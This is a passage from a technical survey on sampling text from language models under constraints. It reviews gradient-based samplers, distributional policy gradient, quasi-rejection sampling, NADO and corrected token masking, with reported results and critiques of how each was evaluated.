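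Forristal and colleagues tested the altered chain on the paraphrases that the language model LLaMA-7B writes of one 13-token sentence, a target they could also sample exactly. They compared the energies (negative log-probabilities) of 1,000 exact samples with those of 100 samples from each chain. The mean energy was closer to that of the exact samples after ten steps of whole-sentence rewriting than after 130 steps of single-token changes. This is better evidence than a task score because it uses real samples from the target for comparison. But energy has the same weakness as a fluency score, since a chain stuck on one of a thousand equally likely texts would have exactly the right energies.

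The style-transfer experiments used ten chains per sentence and kept the output with the lowest energy. This would distort the distribution even if every chain were exact. In the A/B example, keeping the most probable of ten exact draws would return A about once in 26 billion attempts, instead of once in eleven for a single draw.

The experiments scored each output by its similarity to a reference sentence, or as zero if a classifier rejected its style or fluency. For modern English rewritten as Shakespearean, the average score was 0.286 with whole-sentence rewriting and 0.051 with single-token changes. Sampling ten rewrites from Flan-T5-XXL and keeping the one with the lowest energy, without a Markov chain, scored 0.245. In the opposite direction, this method scored slightly higher than the chain, 0.329 against 0.320. The energy combined a style classifier with a measure of similarity to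 the input. It included no language model, so the distribution it defines is not a minimal change to any base model, and the fluency of the outputs came from Flan-T5-XXL's proposals.

### Gradient-based samplers

Choosing good changes to a text is hard because there are so many possible changes. In problems with continuous variables, samplers often use the gradient of the energy U(x) = −log(score), which gives the direction in which the energy rises fastest. Langevin dynamics repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient and adds random noise. Text is discrete, so it can't change by such small steps. However, a language model represents each token by a vector of numbers, its embedding, and can also compute an output for vectors that don't correspond to any token. Three samplers use this to move through a continuous space, and each fails to preserve the target distribution in a different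 way.

*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) represents each position in the text by a vector with one number for each word in the vocabulary. The language model then receives a weighted average of word embeddings. COLD runs Langevin dynamics on these vectors, then turns the result into text. At each position, it takes the k most likely tokens under the language model and keeps the one with the highest value in the vector. Qin and colleagues argue that, with the right noise and shrinking steps, the procedure converges to the distribution that the energy defines.

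That argument concerns the distribution over continuous vectors. Du and colleagues object that this distribution can differ drastically from the target over texts, even though both use the same energy formula. The target sums scores at the points that represent real texts, while the continuous version integrates them over the whole space. Suppose two words have equal scores, but the score stays high over a region five times as large around the first. A sampler that draws a continuous point and then picks the nearest word will return the first word five times as often. That integral may also be infinite, in which case the chain can drift to infinity. Choosing from the k most likely tokens at the end changes the distribution again.

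MuCoLA, from *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022), takes a Langevin step from the current word embeddings and then replaces each resulting vector by the nearest word embedding:

x′ = nearest(x − (α/2) ∇U(x) + √α ξ)

Here α is the step size, ∇U(x) is the gradient and ξ is random noise. The chain uses only the gradients at real texts. Two energy functions can have the same gradients at those texts but different values, and so define different target distributions. MuCoLA would behave identically for both, so it can't sample correctly from both.

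The error is easy to calculate for a one-token text with two possible words, at −1 and +1. If the energy falls linearly by 1 from −1 to +1, the target gives the word at +1 a probability of 73%. In the long run, MuCoLA samples that word 68% of the time with step size α = 1 and 76% of the time with α = 4. Some step size in between gives the correct 73%, but finding it requires already knowing the target probability.

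The usual fix would be to add the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance step, which requires the probability of each proposed move. Here, that is the probability that the noise lands in the region nearest to a given word. Computing it requires integrating a Gaussian over a region with as many dimensions as the embedding, about 1,000 for GPT-2. Du and colleagues report that the approximate integration methods they tried barely worked beyond 100 dimensions.

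In *Structured Voronoi Sampling*, Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023) had already criticised both methods for lacking a valid guarantee. Their alternative divides the embedding space into Voronoi cells, each containing the points nearest to one word, and spreads the word's probability over its cell as a truncated Gaussian. It then samples with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that simulates a particle moving across the energy landscape and handles the jumps in energy at cell boundaries. They proved detailed balance for this method and concluded that it was correct.

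The density inside a cell has to be divided by the cell's Gaussian volume, so that the total over the cell equals the word's probability. That volume is the same kind of integral that blocks the repair of MuCoLA. The proof applies to an ideal version of the method that nobody can run on real embeddings. The implementation assumes that all cells have equal volume, which Du and colleagues call unrealistic for real language models. If two words are equally probable but one has a cell with three times the volume, the sampler returns that word three times as often. The later paper, whose authors include all three from the earlier one, states that the method does not sample correctly from language models.

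### Tests against a known distribution

Du and colleagues tested the samplers on an Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets, that was small enough to compute in full. Each text has five tokens arranged in a circle, and each token is +1 or −1. A text's score is e^(0.42d), where d is the number of neighbouring pairs that agree minus the number that disagree. Of the 32 texts, the two whose tokens are all the same each have a probability of about 16%, while a text with only one agreeing pair has a probability of about 0.6%.

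With so few texts, they could compute MuCoLA's limiting distribution from its transition probabilities, without relying on a finite run. They estimated COLD's from a million simulated points. COLD's limiting distribution was far from the target. MuCoLA's was fairly close to the target for a range of step sizes but did not match it at any of them. Running the samplers longer would not remove these errors.

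They then ran the chains and measured the total variation distance from the target as the samples accumulated. MuCoLA's distance stopped falling before it reached zero. Structured Voronoi Sampling converged and did best overall. It is correct in this model because the only two words, at +1 and −1, have cells of equal volume by symmetry. Its success therefore doesn't show that it is correct for GPT-2, whose cells have no such symmetry. A small exact test can miss a fault that appears only in larger models.

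Du and colleagues propose two corrected samplers. The first, p-NCG, drops the continuous space and chooses directly among real words, with probability

q(x′ | x) ∝ exp(−½ ∇U(x) · (x′ − x) − ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ / 2α)

The first term uses the gradient to favour words that should lower the energy. The second penalises words whose embeddings are far from the current word's, where the gradient is less reliable. The proposal treats each position separately, so normalising it takes one sum over the vocabulary per position, and it can propose changes to many tokens at once. This makes the Metropolis–Hastings step, which corrects the proposal's errors, easy to compute. The other sampler, GwL, changes one token at a time and never proposes the current token. The combined sampler starts with p-NCG and switches to GwL when p-NCG hardly changes anything.

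They also examined whether one could skip the acceptance step and take very small steps instead. For a class of targets that includes the Ising model, the limit of the uncorrected p-NCG chain approaches the target as α shrinks. But the mixing time grows at least in proportion to exp(c/(2α)), where c depends on the distance between texts. With words at +1 and −1 and the ordinary squared distance, c is 4. Reducing α from 1 to 0.1 then raises this factor from about 7 to about 500 million, so reaching the nearly correct limit takes an impractical number of steps.

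A test on a real model ran the samplers on GPT-2 without any constraint and compared the chains' energies with the mean energy of 2,000 exact samples. Both corrected samplers quickly reached the right level, while MuCoLA's energy fell at first and then settled at the wrong level. A sampler can match the mean energy and still have the wrong distribution, so the test reveals MuCoLA's error but doesn't prove that the corrected samplers are accurate. Adding a constraint may also create new regions where chains get stuck, which this test wouldn't detect.

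Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on restaurant descriptions and asked for a particular type of food, such as Italian or Japanese. A soft constraint defined the target by multiplying GPT-2's probability by a power of a classifier's probability for that food type. Each method generated 140 texts of 20 tokens. They measured success with a separate classifier and fluency with perplexity, which is lower when the language model assigns the text a higher probability.

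| Method | Success rate | Perplexity | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, no control | 0.12 | 5.10 | 0.56 |
| FUDGE (a classifier reweights each token) | 0.30 | 5.59 | 0.55 |
| MuCoLA | 0.58 | 33.09 | 0.40 |
| Structured Voronoi Sampling | 0.92 | 13.9 | 0.37 |
| p-NCG | 0.96 | 6.82 | 0.52 |
| p-NCG followed by GwL | 0.99 | 5.17 | 0.44 |

The combined sampler nearly always satisfied the request, and its text was about as fluent as GPT-2's without control. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that their samplers draw from the true target. The result is consistent with that, but the table doesn't include a measure of distance from the target. A sampler that returned only a few likely sentences about each type of food could score just as well on success and perplexity.

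Another weakness of the comparison is that the methods had different target distributions. The classifier's probability was raised to the power 2.0 for MuCoLA, 1.5 for Structured Voronoi Sampling and 1.25 for the corrected samplers. The corrected samplers had the highest success rates even with the lowest power, so the different powers do not explain their higher success rates, but they may explain part of the difference in fluency.

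Exact samples from the corrected samplers' target would have taken little compute here. Accepting each text GPT-2 writes without any control with probability equal to the classifier's probability raised to the power 1.25 produces such samples. GPT-2 wrote about the requested food 12% of the time without control, so each accepted text would take roughly eight draws if the classifier in the energy behaves like the one that judged success. Comparing a few thousand of these texts with each chain's outputs would have tested the samplers on the actual task, including how often each restaurant name or price range appears.

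Exact tests are also possible with large models when few outputs are valid, as Nie and colleagues showed in 2026 by measuring masking in Qwen3-8B. We could test a Markov chain on the same JSON formats by running it many times for a fixed number of steps and counting how often it produces each string. With 24 valid strings and 10,000 runs, random variation in the counts would add only about 0.02 to the measured distance. We wouldn't need importance weights or have to assume that the chain had converged.

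## Experiments with trained approximations of the target

We can train a language model once to approximate the target g and then sample from it token by token, instead of running a Markov chain for every text. Each sample then takes no more compute than a sample from the base model. The trained model won't match g exactly, but filtering or reweighting its outputs can remove part of the error.

### Distributional policy gradient

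Let s be the distribution of the model in training. The divergence KL(g‖s) equals Σₓ g(x) log g(x) minus Σₓ g(x) log s(x), and only the second sum depends on s. Training should therefore raise the average of log s(x) over texts from g. We can't draw those texts directly, but we can draw from a proposal q and use importance weights. Distributional policy gradient (DPG), which Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman introduced in 2019, does this in a loop:

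1. Draw a text x from the proposal q, which at the start is the base model.
2. Compute the weight P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is the text's target score.
3. Adjust the parameters of s slightly in the direction that raises log s(x), by an amount proportional to the weight.
4. After a round of such steps, estimate KL(g‖s) and KL(g‖q). If s is closer to the target than q is, make s the new proposal.

Using P in place of g multiplies every step by Z, which only rescales the learning rate. The 2019 version tested both models on held-out data to determine when to replace the proposal. Khalifa and colleagues had no data from the target, so they used the estimated KL divergence instead.

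Under a hard constraint, the first round gives weight 1 to valid texts and 0 to the rest. If the proposal never changed, DPG would amount to fine-tuning on the base model's valid texts, which is slow when valid texts are rare. A thousand draws from Gemma-2B contain about two texts with "amazing", and the other 998 contribute nothing to training. Once the proposal produces the word a tenth of the time, about a hundred draws in a thousand are useful.

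REINFORCE, the simplest method of reward maximisation, draws from s and uses the reward as the weight. Suppose the model in the A/B example returns the valid A text 90% of the time and the valid B text 10% of the time, as under token masking. With DPG and q = s, the A text comes up nine times as often, but the B text has 90 times the weight (0.9 against 0.01). The updates therefore push up B's probability ten times as strongly as A's, which matches the ratio of the two texts in the target. With REINFORCE, both texts have weight 1, and on average the updates leave the distribution unchanged. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly observes that, in training on correct and incorrect answers, the gradient depends on whether an answer is correct, not on how the model divides probability among the correct ones.

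### GPT-2 under seventeen constraints

Khalifa and colleagues tested DPG on GPT-2 with 17 hard constraints. Nine required a single word, four required at least one word from a list on a topic such as kitchens or politics, and four required a classifier to assign a label such as "very positive" or "clickbait". They compared DPG with three other ways of training the same model:

- REINFORCE with the constraint as the reward.
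- REINFORCE with the target score P(x) as the reward.
- Reward maximisation with a KL penalty, following Ziegler and colleagues.

Plain REINFORCE quickly reached high constraint satisfaction, but it moved very far from GPT-2 and produced phrases such as "performance performance performance". Using P(x) as the reward gave less varied text, because the best policy under that reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. For the "very positive" constraint, the model trained with this reward returned "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in all 10,000 samples.

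On average over the 17 constraints, the KL-penalised model had a slightly higher reward than DPG, but its outputs were less diverse and its training was much less stable. On the "very positive" constraint, two sentences made up about 80% of its 10,000 samples.

DPG came closest to the target as measured by KL(g‖s). This measure somewhat favours DPG because DPG minimises it, whereas the penalised method aims at g_β, a soft version of the target. Counts of repeated sentences are a fairer test because no method optimised them directly.

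When DPG training stopped after 30,000 steps, the average satisfaction rate was still rising but below 100%. To test whether DPG was the cause, Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from GPT-2, which took two days, and kept the roughly 5,000 that contained "amazing". They fine-tuned GPT-2 on these until the loss on held-out texts began to rise. The fine-tuned model satisfied the constraint less often than the DPG model. This made them doubt that GPT-2 can easily learn to include a given word somewhere in its output, though a much larger set of examples might have worked better.

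### Two sources of a shortfall

The experiments on biographies had numerical goals, so it is easy to see how far the trained models fell short.

| Requirement | Women: base → trained (goal 50%) | Profession: base → trained (goal 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half women | 7.4% → 36.7% | no requirement |
| Half women, all in sports | 7.4% → 31.9% | 17.5% → 92.9% |
| Half women, all in art | 7.4% → 36.6% | 11.4% → 88.6% |
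| Half women, all in business | 7.4% → 37.7% | 10.1% → 82.4% |
| Half women, all in science | 7.4% → 28.8% | 1.2% → 74.7% |

Scientists, the rarest profession, fell furthest short of their target. The pattern was similar in the experiment with targets of 40% scientists, 40% artists, 10% business people and 10% athletes. Scientists rose from 1.5% to only 20.1%, while artists reached 31.6% and the other two groups came within two points of their targets.

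A model can miss the 50% goal because the target is wrong or because training failed to reach the target. The weights λ that define the target come from an approximate fit, and the stopping rule would accept a target with only 40% women, so up to 10 of the 13 missing points in the first row could come from the target. We can't use KL(g‖s) to tell the two causes apart, since it measures only the distance to whatever target the fit produced. We would have to estimate the share of women under the target by reweighting draws from the base model, then compare it with the share in the trained model's output.

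The remedies for a bad fit are a larger batch or a stricter stopping rule, and those for a training failure are longer training, a more capable model or a correction at sampling time.

### Quasi-rejection sampling

One such correction uses the trained model as a proposal for rejection sampling. Exact rejection sampling needs a constant at least as large as P(x)/q(x) for every text, and for a neural proposal nobody usually knows one. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, dropped this requirement. Their method, quasi-rejection sampling (QRS), draws x from q and accepts it with probability

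min{1, P(x) / (β q(x))}

Here β is any positive number the user chooses, unrelated to the price β of a KL penalty. The accepted texts follow the distribution

s(x) ∝ min{P(x), β q(x)}

If β is at least as large as every ratio P(x)/q(x), the minimum is always P(x) and the sampler is exact. With a smaller β, the sampler underproduces the texts whose ratio exceeds β. Eikema and colleagues prove that the sampler's total variation distance from the target is at most the total probability of those texts under the target. A larger β lowers this bound but also lowers the acceptance rate.

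Using token masking as the proposal in the A/B example gives these results:

| β | Acceptance rate | Average draws | Share of A | Total variation from g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 5.3 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 13% | 7.7 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 9.1 | 0.09 | 0 |

The bound is very loose here. It equals 0.91 in the first three rows, because the B text has a ratio of 0.9 and holds 91% of the target's probability. Eikema and colleagues also estimate the distance itself by applying importance weights to draws from q.

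The first experiment used QRS to sample GPT-2 texts that must contain "Wikileaks", a word that appears in about one in 10,000 of the base model's texts. Besides the base model, the proposals were a DPG model and GPT-2 with five different prompts, such as "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:". Each estimate used a million draws. The DPG model was the best proposal. With it, QRS reached a very small distance from the target at a higher acceptance rate than filtering the base model. Prompts needed no training, but some worked much better than others.

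The second task was to generate biographies of scientists, half of them women. Of the DPG proposal's samples, 69.0% were about scientists and 27.3% were about women. At an acceptance rate of one in ten, QRS raised these shares to 99.7% and 44.8%, with an estimated total variation distance of 0.27. At one in a thousand, the shares were 99.8% and 49.5%, and the estimated distance was close to zero. These results also help explain the shortfall in the table of biographies. A target fitted by the same procedure had almost exactly the required averages, so nearly all of the error for scientists came from training.

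For nearly exact samples on this task, though, the trained proposal needed more draws than the base model would. The base model wrote about scientists 1.8% of the time and about women scientists 0.14% of the time. If we draw from it and keep every text about a woman scientist and about one in twelve of the texts about other scientists, the accepted texts follow the target exactly. This takes about 360 draws per accepted text, compared with 1,000 for QRS at its most accurate setting. The trained proposal is useful when a user can accept a distance of about 0.27 and wants to make only ten draws per text.

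A third experiment, on paraphrases, shows a limit of the distance estimates. The target was GPT-2 restricted to sentences very close in meaning to a given one, and the proposal translated that sentence into German and back. When QRS accepted one in 100,000 draws, the estimated distances for three sentences were 0.20, 0.42 and nearly zero. But the proposal sampled only from the 30 most likely tokens at each step, so an estimate near zero means only that QRS matches the target on the sentences that the proposal can generate.

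### Prompted and trained proposals

Kim and colleagues used GUARD, which keeps every draw that satisfies the constraint. They compared four ways to get a proposal: prompting the model to satisfy the constraint, fine-tuning on the base model's valid texts, DPG, and DPG starting from the prompted model.

In the last of these, prompting yields many valid texts from the first round, so DPG avoids the early stage when almost every draw has weight zero. Each valid draw is still weighted by its probability under the unprompted model divided by its probability under the proposal. These weights correct for the bias the prompt introduces, so the training target remains g.

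When Gemma-2B had to generate text containing "amazing", each method could draw 800,000 texts for training. Fine-tuning improved at first and then levelled off. With a pass rate of 0.0023, 800,000 draws from the base model yield only about 1,840 valid texts. DPG kept improving, and it did better still when it started from the prompted model. For every fine-tuned proposal, some stage of DPG training from the prompted model had both a higher acceptance rate and a lower KL(g‖s). GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, so a valid text took 2.4 draws on average instead of 435.

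The other task, in which GPT-2 continues a gloomy story to a positive ending, gave a similar ranking. The acceptance rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306, so the average number of draws per accepted text fell from 200 to 3.3.

These gains do not account for training. For "amazing", plain filtering would have produced about 1,840 exact samples from the 800,000 draws used in training. Training therefore saves draws only if someone wants more than about 1,850 texts under the same constraint, without counting the computation for the updates.

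Prompting followed by filtering needed no training and also satisfied the constraint every time, but its outputs were far from g. Kim and colleagues measured the loss of variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how many word sequences the samples share, and with the average similarity of the samples' embeddings. Lower values of both mean more variety.

| Task and sampler | Self-BLEU, word pairs | Self-BLEU, five-word sequences | Embedding similarity |
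|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing": exact samples from g | 0.315 | 0.032 | 0.365 |
| "amazing": DPG and filter | 0.342 | 0.040 | 0.372 |
| "amazing": prompt and filter | 0.438 | 0.156 | 0.488 |
| Positive ending: exact samples from g | 0.744 | 0.337 | 0.876 |
| Positive ending: DPG and filter | 0.753 | 0.344 | 0.868 |
| Positive ending: prompt and filter | 0.827 | 0.554 | 0.956 |

The prompted model also placed the required content earlier in the text. Under the target, "amazing" appears fairly evenly across the 30 tokens, and the DPG samples were similar, but with the prompt the word was heavily concentrated near the start. In the prompted stories, the mood turned positive abruptly and early, although the constraint concerned only the last sentence. Kim and colleagues also estimated a low KL(g‖s) for the DPG proposal, which separately supports it.

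The result depends on which model is the base. If it is the prompted model, filtering its outputs samples exactly from the target distribution, by definition. The experiment shows that a prompt is a poor way to approximate the unprompted model conditioned on the constraint.

### Learning future validity

A trained network can also guide the base model instead of replacing it. In *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, Meng, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to estimate future validity h, the probability that the base model will finish a given prefix validly. They drew complete texts from the base model, checked each against the constraint, and trained the network to predict the result from every prefix. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is exactly h. Their method, NADO, multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by the estimated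 h and renormalises, as in the exact next-token rule.

Meng and colleagues write the objective using the KL divergence from the base model to the sampler. This divergence is infinite for every distribution that satisfies a hard constraint, but the solution they give is still the usual target a(x)b(x)/Z.

Meng and colleagues prove that if every estimate of h is within a factor δ of the truth, KL(g‖s) is less than (2L + 2) log δ for a text of L tokens. With 30 tokens and errors of up to 10%, the bound is 5.9 nats, which guarantees little. It falls to 2 log δ, or 0.19 nats, if the estimates are also consistent, meaning that the estimate for each prefix equals the average of the estimates one token later. This is because the estimates between the start and end of the text then cancel when the next-token probabilities are multiplied. They therefore added a penalty for inconsistent estimates.

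They tested the method on CommonGen, a task that asks for a sentence containing a few given concepts, using GPT-2 Large:

| Model | Concepts included | Overlap with human sentences (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, concepts in the input | 87.0% | 23.5 |
| The same model with NADO | 97.1% | 30.8 |
| Fine-tuned, never shown the concepts | 8.5% | 3.9 |
| The same model with NADO | 96.1% | 26.2 |

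In the last row, the model received the concepts only through the guidance. The consistency penalty had little effect on how many concepts the sentences included, but without it the sentences overlapped less with human-written ones as training went on.

Meng and colleagues also compared NADO with the classifier-based method FUDGE on formal translation. NADO scored about 21 BLEU and FUDGE about 18, and NADO's output was slightly more formal. They attribute the gap to FUDGE's classifier, which was trained on outside text, so its estimates don't describe how the base model would continue. This explanation fits the theory, but the translation test used greedy decoding and neither test measured KL(g‖s). The results therefore show that NADO guides generation usefully, but they don't show that it samples accurately from the target. NADO also doesn't guarantee that outputs meet the constraint, as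 GUARD does, and its best CommonGen result still missed 3% of the concepts.

### Training on verified answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has become a standard way to train models to reason. A program, such as a proof checker, tests each answer, and training rewards the correct ones. Several studies have found that this training makes a model right more often on the first attempt, but that the original model solves more problems when both get many attempts.

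Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, treat the checker as a hard constraint that defines a target g for each prompt. Since g preserves the proportions among correct solutions, they argue that the loss of diversity comes from how training approximates g. Training with a KL penalty minimises KL(s‖g_β), which penalises a model heavily for giving answers that are unlikely under the target but only mildly for leaving out correct ones. DPG minimises KL(g‖s), which becomes large when the model leaves out any substantial part of the target.

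Dymetman computed the consequences exactly in a small example. Each text has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is valid if the first and last match. The base model produces a valid text about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't choose the third to match the first and can't represent the target distribution g.

As the KL penalty weakened, training concentrated probability on the valid texts that such a model can produce by repeating a token. At 1/β = 5, the texts 000, 111 and 222 had 97% of the probability. At 1/β = 10, the text 000 alone had 97%. With the weakest penalties, nearly every output was valid, but the total variation distance from g was about 0.67, slightly more than the base model's 0.65. The same kind of model could have come within about 0.37 of g.

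Minimising KL(g‖s) gave the opposite result. The best model by that measure had a divergence of 1.02 nats from the target, compared with about 6.3 for the collapsed one, but only 39% of its outputs were valid. Filtering makes the low validity worth accepting. By Kim and colleagues' identity, discarding the invalid outputs reduces the divergence to 1.02 + log 0.39, or about 0.08 nats, and takes about 2.6 draws per valid text. Filtering hardly helps the collapsed model, because its outputs already pass.

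Dymetman repeated the training with a model that could represent g exactly, and it still collapsed when the penalty was weak, so limited capacity was not the only cause. The early updates favoured validity so strongly that gradient descent did not reach the true optimum.

#### Divergences between the two directions

Go and colleagues extended DPG in 2023 to f-divergences, a family that includes total variation and both directions of KL divergence. Each member has the form Σₓ g(x) f(s(x)/g(x)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Training draws texts from s and weights each by −f′(s(x)/g(x)), so changing the divergence changes only the weight. For total variation, the weight is ½ for texts the model produces too rarely and −½ for those it produces too often. For KL(s‖g), the weight of an invalid text is minus infinity, so this divergence needs the soft target g_β.

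Kruszewski and colleagues used a one-parameter subfamily with the weight

(g(x)/s(x))^(1−α) − 1

At α = 0 this is DPG. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches KL(s‖g). A model that currently has the masked distribution in the A/B example would get these weights:

| α | Valid A text | Valid B text | Any invalid text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 8.09 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.68 | 2.02 | −1 |
| 0.999 | −0.002 | 0.002 | −1 |

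With α at 0.999, training depends almost entirely on whether a text is valid, much like REINFORCE, whereas with α at 0 it strongly favours valid text that the model underproduces. Large weights also make training unstable, so Kruszewski and colleagues capped them at 10, which limits the correction for texts that the model has almost stopped producing.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They used about 10,000 solvable problems for training and 200 for testing. They measured pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts does.

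GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, had a much higher pass@1 than the base model, but the base model overtook it by pass@16. With α = 0.25, the new method had the highest pass@256 of the methods tested, and its pass@1 was considerably better than the base model's. With α at 0.995 or above, it matched the reinforcement learning methods on pass@1 and usually kept more coverage, though ReMax had better coverage than the version with α = 0.999.

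GRPO and the version with α = 0.999 made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but made many hard problems unsolvable within 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, fewer problems became easier, but only three became unsolvable. On one problem examined closely, GRPO wrote the same proof 16 times.

Neither score measures the distance from g. Under the target, every answer is correct, so both pass@1 and pass@256 would be 100% on every problem that the base model can solve. A model that had memorised one proof per problem would score the same. A fall in pass@256 shows that a model no longer solves some problems within 256 attempts, but doesn't show whether it has lost alternative proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues also counted the proof steps and lemmas that each model used. Models that used a wider variety of them generally had higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. This links the loss of solved problems to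 the loss of alternative proofs, but doesn't measure either against the target.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the KL divergence's direction. The standard GRPO run had no KL penalty, so its objective didn't favour g over any other distribution of correct answers. A GRPO run with β = 0.1 improved accuracy on fewer problems but kept most of the coverage, and it also made only three problems unsolvable. Its ideal optimum, g_β, is very close to g. On a problem that the base model solves once in 100 attempts, g_β would succeed 99.6% of the time. The run's gains were therefore smaller because training didn't reach this optimum.

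*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that models trained with the usual penalty, KL(s‖a), ended up with one style of solution, while models trained with a penalty on KL(a‖s) kept several. The paper's explanation, that the usual direction forces the model towards a single likely solution, doesn't hold for the exact optimum when the reward is yes-or-no. With either penalty, that optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by one factor and every incorrect answer by another, so all correct answers keep their original proportions. The difference in style must come from what the model can represent or from the path that training takes.

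Kruszewski and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether the low diversity comes from the path of training or the limits of the model. Training would start with a low α and raise it gradually. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at the high α throughout, the path of training would be part of the cause. If it were no more diverse, the limits of the model would be the likelier explanation. Their evidence comes from one task and one base model.

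## Experiments with corrected token masking

Another way to approach the target g is to correct the texts that token masking produces, leaving the base model unchanged. In the A/B example, masking usually returns the valid A text, which has an importance weight of 0.01, and rarely the valid B text, which has a weight of 0.9. The average weight of masked texts is Z.

The simplest correction is to draw several masked texts and return one of them, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. Every output is valid, regardless of the number of draws. If ten draws contain nine A texts and one B text, the A texts have a total weight of 0.09 and the B text has a weight of 0.9. The program then returns B ten times out of eleven, as under the target g. But 35% of ten-draw batches contain no B text, and the program can then only return A. Over all batches, A's share is 39% with ten draws and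 13% with forty, compared with 9% under g.

### Learning from earlier samples

Park and colleagues proposed a sampler called ASAp, short for adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures. It applies the exact next-token rule with an estimate h̃ in place of the future validity h. At the start, h̃ is 1 for every prefix that the grammar allows, so the first output is an ordinary masked text. The program then goes back through that text from end to start and updates each prefix y:

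h̃(y) = Σᵥ a(v | y) · h̃(yv)

Here h̃(yv) is 0 for tokens that the mask removed and 1 for allowed tokens that the program hasn't tried yet.

Suppose the first text in the A/B example starts with A. The mask removes 99% of the probability after A, so h̃(A) falls to 0.01, while h̃(B) is still 1. The second text then starts with A with probability 0.009/(0.009 + 0.1), or 8%. Once a text has also started with B, h̃(B) is 0.9 and the sampler matches g exactly. Averaged over many runs, 90% of first texts start with A, compared with 17% of second texts and 10% of third texts.

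But if the first text is B, h̃(B) falls to 0.9 while h̃(A) stays at 1, so A's share rises from 90% to 91%. ASAp can therefore move away from the target before it moves closer.

Park and colleagues prove that h̃ never falls below h. The gap is the base model's probability of continuing the prefix into an invalid text that the program hasn't yet ruled out. This gap shrinks to zero as samples accumulate, if the base model rarely generates very long texts.

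Convergence can be slow because each sample rules out failures along only one path. If A is instead followed by nine free choices between two tokens, and then by the ending that survives with probability 0.01, there are 512 valid A texts with the same total probability as before. Each new one sampled lowers h̃(A) by only about 0.002. After 256 different A texts, h̃(A) is about 0.5 and the sampler still starts with A 83% of the time.

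*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes a variant that draws texts without a mask, rejects the invalid ones and excludes them from later draws. Its outputs follow g exactly, since excluding invalid texts doesn't change the relative probabilities of valid ones. The method works well if a few errors account for most of the probability of failure, but if there are many errors, it has to draw each one before excluding it and becomes about as slow as rejection sampling.

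Park and colleagues tested ASAp on Mistral-7B with 36 problems: 15 on string-handling programs, 15 on formulas over short binary numbers, and six on parse trees of English sentences. They drew 2,000 texts per problem and compared an average computed from the samples with its estimated value under the target distribution. ASAp had a lower total squared error than masking on the string problems (1.24 versus 2.26) and the binary problems (0.80 versus 1.85), but a higher one on the parsing problems (0.16 versus 0.11).

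"Grammar-Aligned Decoding" identifies slow convergence as ASAp's main limitation. On some problems, the measured KL divergence barely improved in 2,000 samples. On one problem, masking had a lower measured divergence than ASAp because it happened to favour the most likely output, which lowers the empirical measure KL(ŝ‖a). Both methods were still far from the target's average on that problem.

### Metropolis–Hastings with masked proposals

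Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start a Markov chain from a masked text and then repeat three steps:

1. Choose a position in the current text x and keep everything before it.
2. Generate the rest again with masking, which gives a proposed text x′.
3. Move to x′ with the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance probability, and otherwise stay at x.

After k rounds, the program returns the current text. The acceptance rule uses the probability of proposing x′ from x, which is a sum over all the cut positions that could have produced x′.

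The three versions of the sampler differ in where they cut. Uniform chooses any position with equal probability. Priority favours positions where the base model is uncertain about the next token. Restart always regenerates the whole text, so its proposal probability is just the masked probability s(x′). Its acceptance probability is then

min{1, [a(x′) s(x)] / [a(x) s(x′)]} = min{1, w(x′)/w(x)}

where w is the importance weight. In the A/B example, this is the chain that still returns A 34% of the time after ten steps.

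Uniform is slower in this example because half of its steps cut after the first token and regenerate the same ending, which changes nothing. After ten steps, A's share is still 55%. Regenerating only the end should work better for a long text that already has a suitable beginning.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that every output is valid and that the total variation distance from g never increases from one step to the next. The second property holds for any Markov chain that preserves g, including one that rarely changes state.

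They ran the chains on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same 36 problems as Park and colleagues. Each version produced 100 outputs per problem, with up to ten steps per output. The table shows the geometric mean of the factor by which the measured KL divergence was lower after ten steps.

| Proposal | Lower than masking by | Lower than ASAp by |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.11 times | 3.99 times |
| Priority | 2.42 times | 5.08 times |
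| Restart | 5.07 times | 8.70 times |

The comparison with ASAp uses ten steps for each method, which is very few for ASAp. In the example with 512 valid A texts, ASAp would still return A about 91% of the time after ten samples, while Restart would return it 34% of the time, because every A text has the same weight of 0.01. For the SQLite test scripts, 100 ASAp samples had a higher measured divergence than masking. But ASAp's estimates keep improving over thousands of samples, whereas each new chain starts from scratch.

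The comparison with masking doesn't account for compute. A ten-step Restart chain generates eleven texts for each output, while masking generates one. Also, because the measure gives better scores to likely texts, a fivefold reduction doesn't mean that the sampler is five times closer to g.

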